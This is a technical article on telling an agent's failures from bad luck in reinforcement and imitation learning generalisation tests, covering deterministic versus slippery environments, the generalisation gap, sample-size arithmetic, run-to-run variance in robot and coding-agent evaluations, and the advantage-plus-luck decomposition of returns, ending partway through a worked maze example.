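# Deterministic environments in generalisation studies: telling an agent's failures from bad luck

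## Generalisation tests and where chance enters them

A generalisation study trains an agent in some situations and tests it in others, to see whether what it learned carries over. Researchers run such studies in reinforcement learning and imitation learning, two branches of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions. The results are easy to misread when the test environment is random. An agent that fails may have chosen badly, or it may have chosen well and had bad luck, and the score is the same in both cases. One remedy is to test in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same consequence. This removes one source of chance from the test, though several others remain.

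### Agents, policies and returns

At each step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a next state. In a maze, the state is the layout together with the agent's position, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. For example, it might include "at this corner, go right". *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schökopf, 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, so an entry could also be "at this corner, go right nine times in ten".

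The *transition function* gives the next state from the current state and action. For example, moving right from one tile leads to the tile beside it. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, such as a trip through a maze, an example Sutton and Barto give in *Reinforcement Learning*. Some steps carry a numerical reward, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards an agent collects in one episode. Many learning algorithms use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, but Irpan and Song (2019) note in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that researchers commonly drop the discount when measuring actual performance.

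In *reinforcement learning* the agent learns by trial and error, and training adjusts its policy to raise the expected return. A maze agent first reaches the goal by accident, then becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led there. In *imitation learning* the agent learns from a teacher, either a person or another program. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) describe the data as demonstrations, each a state paired with the action the teacher took there. Training minimises the difference between the teacher's actions and the learner's over the recorded states. A maze agent trained this way would learn from recorded solutions and never receive a reward.

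The two methods differ in training but are usually tested in the same way. Evaluators usually score an imitation learner by running it in the environment and measuring how well it does, though they could instead compare its choices with a recording. Randomness in the environment therefore affects the scores of both kinds of learner.

### Deterministic and stochastic transitions

Write $s$ for the current state, $a$ for the action and $s'$ for the next state. Transitions are deterministic if each state and action lead to exactly one next state, so that an ordinary function $h$ describes them:

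$$s' = h(s,a)$$

Transitions are stochastic if each state and action lead to one of several next states, with fixed probabilities:

$$s' \sim P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". The probabilities are the same on every visit, but the outcome of the draw can differ. Determinism is the special case in which $P(s' \mid s,a)$ equals 1 for one next state and 0 for all others.

Determinism in this sense is a property of the environment, and the agent may not know about it. An agent in an unfamiliar maze can be unsure where a move will lead even though the move always leads to the same place. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition and extends it to rewards, but it also uses the term more loosely and counts any environment whose transitions are too hard to model, such as the live web, as nondeterministic.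 A website may follow strict rules on its own servers, but that doesn't help an evaluator who cannot write those rules down or keep them from changing.

Writers on imitation learning sometimes build determinism into the notation. Gavenski and colleagues define the transition dynamics as a function from a state and an action to a state, which rules out random outcomes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead describes the transition function as "possibly stochastic". The difference matters mainly when someone has to explain a failed episode.

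### The rules of a small maze

In a toy example, an agent starts on one tile of a maze and has to reach a goal tile. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it falls into a pit. No other step carries a reward, so the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The agent trains on mazes whose solution takes 4 moves. It then faces test mazes whose solution takes 8.

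The maze comes in two versions. In the deterministic version a correct move always brings the agent to the tile it was heading for, and the agent ends up in a pit only if its policy steers it there. In the slippery version each correct move has a 5% chance of ending in a pit:

$$P(\text{next tile} \mid s,a) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{pit} \mid s,a) = 0.05$$

The 5% chance applies at every correct move, in both training and test mazes, regardless of how good the policy is. Even a perfect policy therefore sometimes fails in the slippery version, and it fails more often on longer routes.

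Gymnasium, a standard software library of practice environments, includes a well-known game similar to the toy maze, called *Frozen Lake*. The player must cross a small grid of ice with holes in it to reach a goal. A single setting turns the slipperiness on or off. When it is on, the intended move succeeds by default only one time in three, and otherwise the player slides to a neighbouring tile it did not aim for. The reward is again 1 at the goal and 0 in a hole. Every slip is fatal in the toy maze, but *Frozen Lake* is more forgiving because the player can often recover from one.

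### How a generalisation test works

A *level* is one instance of a task, such as one maze layout with its start and goal. The experimenter divides the levels into a training set and a test set, trains the agent on the first, freezes the policy, and runs it on the second. Kirk and colleagues call this setting "zero-shot" because the agent gets no training on the test levels.

The standard example of a generalisation test is Procgen, OpenAI's suite of video games with program-generated levels. Each level comes from a *seed*, the number that starts a pseudo-random generator and so fixes all its later draws. The usual protocol is to train on a fixed set of 200 levels for 25 million steps and then test on the full range of levels the program can produce. In imitation learning, *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) uses Labyrinth, a benchmark of mazes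 in which no maze appears in more than one set. Such separation was unusual for a long time. Kirk and colleagues complain that much work in reinforcement learning tested a policy on exactly the environment it had trained on, where memory alone can produce a high score.

The usual summary of such a test is the *generalisation gap*, the performance on training levels minus the performance on unseen test levels. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) gives it in this form:

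$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} V^{\pi}_{x} \;-\; \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} V^{\pi}_{x}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $X_{\text{train}}$ and $X_{\text{test}}$ are the two sets of levels, and $V^{\pi}_{x}$ is the policy's expected return on level $x$, averaged over everything random that can happen within the level. A policy that averages 0.9 on the training levels and 0.6 on the test levels has a gap of 0.3. An experimenter estimates $V^{\pi}_{x}$ from a finite number of episodes, perhaps one per level.

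The gap has weaknesses unrelated to sampling. A policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and so scores a perfect gap of zero. And if the test levels are harder than the training levels, the gap grows even if the policy is no worse at applying what it learned. For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap only to supplement test performance. The second weakness is mild when training and test levels come from the same distribution, as in Procgen, but serious in the toy maze, where every test level is twice as long as any training level.

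### Six places where chance can enter

| Source of chance | What varies | Do deterministic transitions remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of levels | Which mazes land in the training and test sets | No |
| Start state | Where the agent begins, if the level leaves this open | No |
| Transitions | Whether a correct move slips into a pit | Yes |
| Sampling of actions | Which move the agent makes when its policy gives several a chance | No |
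| Training run | Which policy comes out of training | No |
| Simulator or hardware | Rounding, timing and the order of computations | No |

Deterministic transitions remove one of the six sources of chance. Pan and Schölkopf use a lottery to illustrate the boundary between an agent's randomness and its environment's. Two people each pick their favourite numbers, and one of them wins. The draw is random and the picks may be too, but the players control only their picks. Deterministic transitions correspond to a lottery with a known, fixed draw, in which the players can still pick at random.

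**Levels.** Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the chance in which tasks an evaluator happens to draw from the chance in how each attempt goes. They write about agents built on language models, but the statistics carry over to maze levels. Suppose an evaluator draws $M$ levels at random and makes $N$ attempts at each. Let $\rho$ be the agent's true probability of success on a level, and $\tau^2$ the variance of $\rho$ from level to level. The variance of the average success rate $\bar p$ is then

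$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

More attempts shrink only the second term. Shrinking the first requires more levels, and no number of attempts corrects an unrepresentative set of levels. If nothing within a level is random, the agent either always solves that level or never does, so $\rho$ is 1 or 0 and the second term vanishes. One attempt per level is then enough, but the uncertainty about levels outside the test set remains in full.

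**Start states.** Irpan and Song discuss a set of simulated physics tasks in which only the agent's starting state is random. One can describe such a task as a single environment with a random start, or as a large family of fully deterministic environments, one for each seed. They admit that the line between randomness within an environment and randomness between environments "may be subjective". In the toy maze, the level fixes the start, so any randomness in the start comes from the choice of level. Kirk and colleagues observe that one could in theory treat random transitions the same way, by counting the simulator's seed as part of the level, but they decline to do so because nobody can choose the seed outside a simulator.

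**Actions.** A policy that samples its actions can succeed and fail on the same level even when the environment is deterministic. Language-model agents are an extreme case. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes this to small differences in sampling, such as which application the agent opens first, that lead to quite different sequences of actions. That is plausible, although repeated runs seldom isolate one cause. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, delays and unstable replies from outside services alongside the model's own sampling. By the definitions above, an outside service that sometimes fails to answer is a stochastic transition.

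Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) measured separately how several sources of chance in training affect final scores on the Atari game Breakout. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they built a training program that controlled every source of chance, then let one source vary at a time and trained five networks for each. With everything fixed, all five runs were identical. When only the networks' random initial weights varied, the standard deviation of the final scores was 44% of their mean. It was 17% when only the random exploratory moves during training varied, and 7% when only the random selection of training data varied. Five networks per source are too few to rank the sources firmly, but they are enough to show that the same method can produce very different policies in a deterministic game.

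Random transitions can also affect results through training. Nagarajan and colleagues trained another group with *sticky actions*, where the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25. The spread in final scores was 38%. Making only the test deterministic therefore doesn't remove any effect that random transitions had on the policy during training.

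**Hardware.** Graphics processors do not always perform the same arithmetic in the same order, so rounding errors vary. In the Breakout experiment, this alone produced a spread of 12% by the end of training, and the fully controlled program still gave different learning curves on two machines. Results can also vary between runs of a model that has already been trained. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. They set the sampling temperature to 0, which should make a language model always choose its most probable next word, but one agent's success rate still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute this to the software and hardware that run the model and to the environment, without estimating how much each contributed.

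Nagarajan and colleagues used deterministic transitions and also removed other sources of chance from their measurements. They had each trained network always take the action it rated highest, so actions were not sampled. In a deterministic game, all of a network's episodes from one starting point would then have been identical, so they prepared 100 different start states and gave every network the same 100. Any difference in score between two networks therefore came from what the networks had learned.

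## How random transitions make a failure hard to read

Nagarajan and colleagues could attribute every difference in score in their Breakout experiment to what the agents learned, but an evaluator who tests agents in the slippery maze cannot. Slips make a single failure weaker evidence against the agent, distort the generalisation gap, and hide real differences between agents. In mazes where a slip is not fatal, it can also be unclear whether a failure counts as bad luck.

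### What one failure is worth

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on an 8-move level and the agent ends up in a pit. A perfect policy completes all eight moves with probability $0.95^8$, or about 0.66, so it fails about 34% of the time. The failure is some evidence against the agent, but it is unclear how much.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an answer once the evaluator has said which kinds of agent are possible. In the simplest case the agent is either perfect or so bad that it always fails, and the evaluator starts with even odds between the two. After one failure,

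$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.34} \approx 0.75$$

After one failure, there is still a one in four chance that the agent is perfect. A second failure in a row raises the probability that the agent is bad to 0.90, and a third raises it to 0.96. In the deterministic maze, a perfect agent never fails, so its failure probability in the formula drops from 0.34 to 0, and a single failure shows that the agent is bad.

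Real cases are usually harder than this, because an agent that always fails is easy to tell from a perfect one. If the alternative is an agent that succeeds 56% of the time instead of 66%, a single failure raises the evaluator's probability that the agent is flawed from 0.50 to only 0.56. The starting odds also matter. An evaluator who has seen the agent do well in training might begin 90% sure that it is perfect. After two failures in a row, that evaluator would still be almost exactly undecided between a perfect agent and one that always fails. If the initial trust was well founded, this indecision is reasonable, because a perfect agent fails twice in a row on 8-move levels about one time in nine.

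### A gap without a generalisation failure

The *ceiling* of a level is the expected score of the best possible policy on it. In the slippery maze the ceiling is $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ on the 4-move training levels and $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$ on the 8-move test levels, so even a perfect agent shows a generalisation gap of 15 points. In the deterministic maze both ceilings are 1, so any gap comes from the agent, even though longer mazes may still be harder for a learner.

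The 15 points are a difference between two expected scores, so running more episodes only measures that difference more precisely and does not help with this problem.

The spurious gap grows and then shrinks as the slip rate rises. If each move succeeds with probability $q$, and training routes take four moves and test routes eight, a perfect agent's gap is $q^4 - q^8$. With a 1% chance of slipping, the gap is about 4 points. It peaks at 25 points when the chance of slipping is about 16%, where a perfect agent solves half the training levels and a quarter of the test levels. Beyond that, the gap shrinks because even a perfect agent comes to fail nearly everywhere, so a small gap can come from a very noisy environment.

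An evaluator who knows the best possible scores in training and on the test can compare the agent's scores with them. If an agent scores 0.81 in training and 0.56 on the test, and the best possible score is 15 points lower on the test, then 15 points of the 25-point drop were unavoidable and the other 10 are the agent's failure. This comparison is easy in a toy maze with published rules, but in most environments nobody knows what the best possible policy would score.

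Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, get around this by working backwards. They first choose what the best policy's expected cost should be from every state, and then derive an environment in which that choice is correct. Their environments are noisy control problems, in which the agent tries to keep costs low. In the main family, noise raises the best policy's expected cost by a fixed amount:

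$$b = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\Sigma$ describes the size of the noise, $P$ is a matrix describing how fast the cost rises as the state moves away from its target, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. No policy can avoid $b$, just as no policy can recover the missing 34 points on an 8-move level. An evaluator who knows $b$ can measure how far an agent falls short of the best achievable result, but this works only in environments built for the purpose.

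Engineers who expect random failures sometimes allow for them in the goal. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a labyrinth of rooms, some of which contain lava. A separately trained component crosses each room, and the system as a whole has to reach the exit with a probability of at least 0.95. On a route of eight rooms, the system would meet this goal if each component succeeded 99.4% of the time. Components that each succeeded 95% of the time would get the system through only 66% of the time. But a component's success rate combines the effects of its own mistakes and the environment's randomness. Engineers can use it to judge whether the system is good enough, but not to explain why the system failed on a given occasion.

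### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator compares two agents on 8-move levels. One is perfect, and the other finds the way on 85% of levels and walks into a pit on the rest. In the slippery maze, the perfect agent succeeds 66% of the time and the other 56%. How many episodes does it take to tell them apart?

Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of runs $n$ that each agent needs:

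$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

They apply the formula to runs of a whole benchmark, but it works equally well for single episodes. $\Delta$ is the true difference between the agents and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result. The two $z$ values depend on the error rates the evaluator will tolerate. By the usual convention, an evaluator accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference between two equal agents (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), which gives values of 1.96 and 0.84.

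If a success counts 1 and a failure 0, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaged over the two agents, this gives $\sigma^2 \approx 0.235$, and

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.235}{0.10^2} \approx 370$$

So each agent needs about 370 episodes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a similar figure of 356 trials per policy to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference in success rates. If the weaker agent trailed by 5 points instead of 10, each agent would need about 1,450 episodes.

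In the deterministic maze, the same two agents score 100% and 85%, and the formula gives about 45 levels for each agent, though it is only rough when one of the rates is 100%. The difference between the agents has grown from 10 points to 15 because slips no longer ruin episodes that both would have won. The perfect agent's results no longer vary, and the only remaining luck is in which levels the evaluator draws.

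### When the agent could have recovered

In the toy maze every slip is fatal, so a fall caused by a slip is purely bad luck. In a modified maze, a slip instead pushes the agent into a side passage with a way back to the route. Suppose two agents know the route equally well, but only one always finds its way back after a slip. The other wanders in the side passage until the episode ends, because its teacher never slipped and so none of its demonstrations covered the side passages.

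On 8-move levels, the first agent always succeeds. The second fails whenever it slips at least once, which is 34% of the time. In each of these failures, the agent would have reached the goal if it had not slipped, and a better agent would have reached it despite the slip. The slip and the weak policy are therefore both causes of the failure, in the ordinary sense of the word.

The episodes don't determine how to divide the blame between the slips and the second agent's inability to recover from them. If the slips stopped, the agent's failure rate would drop from 34% to zero. It would also drop to zero if the slips continued and the agent learned to recover. Each cause therefore accounts for all 34 points, and the two shares add up to 200%. An evaluator could split the blame equally, but that would be a convention, and nothing in the episodes supports it over any other split. More data or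 a perfect recording of every step would not help, because the evaluator in this example already knows everything that happened.

The generalisation gap is also hard to interpret. The second agent scores 81% on 4-move levels and 66% on 8-move levels, the same 15-point gap that a perfect agent shows in the original maze. This time the best possible score is 100% on both sets, so the shortfall comes from the agent's behaviour. It knows the long routes perfectly but cannot recover from slips, and longer routes give it more chances to slip. Someone who concluded from the gap that the agent struggles with long mazes might add long mazes to the training set, but this would change nothing if those mazes had no slips.

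In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an AI agent directs a robot by calling a learned movement policy, and it can call the policy again if the first attempt leaves the task unfinished. For one such system, 36.8% of episodes with a later call succeeded, compared with 90.6% of the others. Later calls also tended to start farther from the situations in the policy's training data than the first calls of the system the paper proposes. The success rates fit two explanations. The policy may cope badly with unfamiliar positions, or the episodes with later calls may have been harder from the start, since, as the paper points out, the agent makes those calls only after something has gone wrong.

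Detailed records help to tell an agent's failures from bad luck, but they don't settle the question. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded 1,340 episodes in which a small robot arm tried to put a ball in a basket, and sorted them by how far the arm got. One policy, trained on 50 demonstrations, closed its gripper on the ball at the first attempt in 31 of 40 episodes and got hold of it at some point in at least 37, so it recovered from a first miss at least six times. The recordings show the stage at which each failed episode went wrong, but not whether a better policy would have succeeded. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, a comparison of six robot policies. They refuse to label failures as errors of perception, planning or recovery unless someone has annotated the individual episodes.

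Formal methods can split an effect between causes, but the split depends on which action the analyst imagines changing. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) considers what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and divides the change in outcome into a part that runs through the environment and a part that runs through the agents' later responses. In one of its experiments, a planner tells a second agent which object to pick up. Changing the planner's instruction has the same total effect as changing the second agent's pickup directly, but the effect divides differently. The instruction works entirely through the second agent's response, since the planner cannot move anything itself, while the pickup works through both the environment and later responses. Any formal split of the return into skill and luck has to include a similar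 choice in its definition.

### Run-to-run variation in current evaluations

Robotics researchers often work with far fewer than 370 episodes. In *SkillWeaver*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on four simulated tasks with 24 episodes each, so one episode moves a task's score by about 4 points. The same trained policy also scored differently from one evaluation to the next, which they attribute to random sampling of actions and the sensitivity of simulated contact between objects, where a tiny difference in position can decide whether a grasp holds.

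They responded by running each evaluation several times and reporting the best run, which makes the problem worse. Their average of 77.1% comes from 96 episodes. If those were independent trials, the average would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of three runs would average 3 to 4 points above the true rate. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the 24 starting configurations are the same each time and some may be easy or hopeless for a given policy. Still, a score chosen this way is not comparable with one from a single run.

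*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers that followed standard practice in testing robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition were typical. None of the papers reported confidence intervals. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that with 10 trials and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 30 points in each direction, and it recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a warning from a group at the Toyota Research Institute about a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The width of that interval supports the warning, at least for papers that report differences of 10 points or less.

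Researchers run so few trials because trials are expensive. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6, puts a full evaluation at 2,100 episodes for each design, and the model reads several million tokens (word fragments) in a single episode. Yet running each task once gives erratic scores. On some tasks a success earns 100 points and a partial result at most 50, so a single near miss can lower the task's score by half or more.

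Luck can also make an agent look better than it is. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a task of picking up objects with a robot. The model succeeded in all 8 episodes of a small test, which on its own would make the task look solved, but in 42 of 50 under the official protocol. An agent with a true success rate of 84% would succeed in all 8 episodes about one time in four, so the two results are compatible.

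Cowling measured the noise by retesting the same trained policies on the same ten object arrangements. Two tests of one policy differed by an average of 2 successes in 10. Even with 40 episodes per condition, Cowling treats differences of less than about 25 percentage points as unresolved. With the most training data, one policy succeeded in 35 of 40 episodes and another in 29 of 40, and Cowling does not claim that the first is better.

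Evaluations of language-model agents have the same problem, and Bjarnason and colleagues have unusually good data on it. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its commands) and at two sampling temperatures. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Most papers in the area report a single run, but at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

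Those spreads look small next to the robotics figures, but each run's score is an average across 500 problems. Chance matters much more on any one problem. In one of the scaffolds, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Its results were therefore mixed on about 37% of the problems, and a single failure on one of those is about as ambiguous as a single fall in the slippery maze. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, found a similar pattern when it ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

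Very small differences can decide such cases. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same model on the same problem, at temperature 0, which were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the model then searched for the relevant code in a file it assumed was the right one, while in the other it searched the whole directory. In the first run, it found the right file but inserted its correction in the wrong place and broke the program. The second run succeeded. The runs diverged by chance, but a more careful agent might have noticed the broken code and repaired it, so this failure too has a mixed cause.

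None of these studies isolates random transitions from the other sources of chance, and one suggests that transitions can matter very little. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They combined three agents with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under identical settings. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and they estimate that a reliable comparison would take 39 to 113 runs per pairing. But rerunning a finished program from scratch changed its score by no more than about 0.0002.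 Making the task itself fully deterministic would have removed almost none of the variation, because nearly all of it arose while the agents were working, from the models' sampling and the hosted services that ran them.

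## How a return divides into the agent's part and chance's part

Someone who knows the rules of an environment can divide the return of one episode into a part due to the agent's actions and a part due to random transitions. Pan and Schölkopf derived this division in *Skill or Luck?* to speed up learning, but an evaluator can use the same equation to interpret a failure. In a deterministic environment, the part due to chance is zero in every episode, which is the formal argument for testing agents there.

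### Value, action value and advantage

The *value* of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy $\pi$. The *action value*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose a maze agent stands at a fork where one way leads to the goal, for a return of 1, and the other to a pit, for a return of 0. If its policy picks each way half the time, the value of the fork is 0.5. Going towards the goal has an action value of 1 and so an advantage of +0.5, while going towards the pit has an advantage of −0.5. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

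The advantage can also be read as the causal effect of an action. Measuring that effect requires an alternative to compare the action with, and an agent usually has several. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, compare each action with what would normally have happened, meaning the average over the policy's own choices. The difference in expected return is exactly $A^{\pi}$.

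### Why the advantages add up in a deterministic environment

Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. In a deterministic environment the action $a_t$ leads to one particular next state $s_{t+1}$, so its action value is the reward now plus the discounted value of that state. Subtracting $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ gives the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

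Now add up the advantages over the whole episode, giving step $t$ the weight $\gamma^t$, as the return does. The rewards add up to the return $G$. Almost all the values cancel, because each state's value appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives there, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. In a three-step episode without discounting, the values are

$$[V(s_1) - V(s_0)] + [V(s_2) - V(s_1)] + [V(s_3) - V(s_2)] = V(s_3) - V(s_0)$$

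The last value, $V(s_3)$, is zero because there is nothing left to collect once the episode has ended. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the starting value is left, so

$$G = V^{\pi}(s_0) + \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$$

In every episode, the return exactly equals what the policy $\pi$ would earn on average from the start, plus the effects of the actions the agent took. This holds even if the agent followed a different policy, so an evaluator can choose which policy to measure the agent against.

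### The luck term

When transitions are stochastic, the action value contains an average over the possible next states:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s') \mid s_t,a_t]$$

The agent lands in only one of those states, and its value usually differs from the average. The plus and minus terms therefore no longer cancel. What is left over at step $t$ is

$$B_t = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s') \mid s_t,a_t]$$

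This is the luck term: the value of the state where the agent landed, minus the average value of the states where it could have landed. With it, and with $A_t$ as shorthand for the advantage at step $t$, the equation is exact again:

$$G = V^{\pi}(s_0) + \sum_{t} \gamma^t A_t + \sum_{t} \gamma^{t+1} B_t$$

Pan and Schölkopf explain $B$ by imagining a second player, nature, who responds to the agent's action by picking the next state with the probabilities in the transition function. $B$ is the advantage of nature's move. Like any advantage, it averages to zero, here over the possible next states. If only one next state is possible, $B$ is therefore zero whatever the policy.

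Poker researchers worked out a similar split earlier, because poker results are noisy. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, describe a hand in which Alice holds a pair of jacks and loses a large pot to Bob, whose weak cards become three sixes when the first shared cards are dealt. Alice cautiously checks and calls on the last round, and loses less than a typical player would. They conclude that Alice outplayed Bob and lost because of an unlucky deal. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, write a player's result as the sum of skill, luck and the value of the player's position, which corresponds to $V(s_0)$.

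Pan and Schölkopf's experiments support the claim that the luck term matters only where there is chance, although the experiments concern learning rather than the diagnosis of failures. They trained agents on five simplified Atari games, with and without the luck term in the learning rule. In Seaquest, which has random transitions, agents that learned from 8-step stretches of play scored 839 on average with the luck term and 414 without it. In Breakout, which they class as deterministic, scores were about the same with and without it. Space Invaders also has deterministic transitions, but the luck term still helped somewhat, probably because the agent cannot see everything that determines what happens next.

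### Measuring against the best policy

An evaluator who wants to find errors can take the optimal policy as the reference. Write $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ for its value, action value and advantage. $V^*(s_0)$ is then the ceiling of the level. No action can be better than the best one available, so $A^*$ is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the agent's action was as good as any other. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the equation becomes

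$$V^*(s_0) - G = \sum_t \left( -A^*(s_t,a_t) \right)$$

The left side is the shortfall from the best possible return. The right side is a sum of errors, one for each time step, and each is zero or positive. A good move adds zero to the sum, so it cannot cancel an earlier mistake. If a deterministic episode falls short of the best possible return, the agent took at least one action that was worse than another it could have taken.

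Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum *regret* and use it to model which of two pieces of behaviour people prefer. They warn against using the deterministic formula in random environments, where $V^*(s_t) - [r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})]$ depends on both the quality of the action and chance. A perfect action with a bad outcome can then look worse than a poor action with a good one. They add a correction at each step to remove the effect of chance.

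### Two falls in the slippery maze

If the agent in the slippery maze collects its reward on the final tile and rewards are not discounted, the goal has a value of 1 and a pit has a value of 0. Each correct move succeeds 95% of the time, so a tile $k$ moves from the goal has a value of $0.95^k$ under the best policy.

An agent on an 8-move level makes three correct moves and slips on the third:

| Move | Value before the move | Average value after it | Value where the agent landed | Skill term $A^*$ | Luck term $B^*$ |
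|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.698 | 0 | +0.035 |
| 2 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.735 | 0 | +0.037 |
| 3 (slip) | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0 | 0 | −0.735 |

The luck terms sum to −0.663, which equals $G - V^*(s_0) = 0 - 0.663$. The first two moves count as slightly good luck because the agent could have slipped but didn't. All the skill terms are zero, so the agent chose an optimal action at every step.

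Suppose another agent makes the same first two moves, then walks straight into a pit on the third. Its luck terms for the first two moves are again +0.035 and +0.037, but on the third move the skill term is −0.735 and the luck term is zero. The two episodes have the same return and the same number of moves, so only the split into skill and luck shows which agent made a mistake.

Luck averages to zero over many episodes, but not within a single episode. When a perfect agent completes an 8-move level, its luck terms sum to +0.337. When it fails, they sum to −0.663, no matter where on the route it slipped. It succeeds 66% of the time, so these totals average to zero. Averaging does not remove differences in the starting value, $V^*(s_0)$. A perfect agent's 15-point generalisation gap is the difference in this value between training and test levels, and is not due to skill or luck.

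### A wrong turn in the deterministic maze

In the deterministic maze, every luck term is zero, and $V^*$ is 1 on every tile from which the agent can still reach the goal. An agent that walks into a pit loses the full 1 point on that move.

A wrong turn is more complicated. Suppose the agent has 12 moves to complete an 8-move level. The state must then include the number of moves left, because the value of a tile depends on it. The agent makes two correct moves, enters a long dead end on the third and keeps walking until it runs out of moves. The last column of the table includes a penalty of 0.01 for every move.

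| Move | Moves needed to reach the goal afterwards | Moves left | $A^*$ without a step cost | $A^*$ with a step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (wrong turn) | 7 | 9 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | −1 | −1.00 |

Without a step penalty, the whole loss falls on move 5. After move 4, a perfect policy could still have turned round and reached the goal on move 12, just in time and with a full return of 1, so by this measure the wrong turn itself lost nothing. If the agent had turned round then, its score would not have shown the detour.

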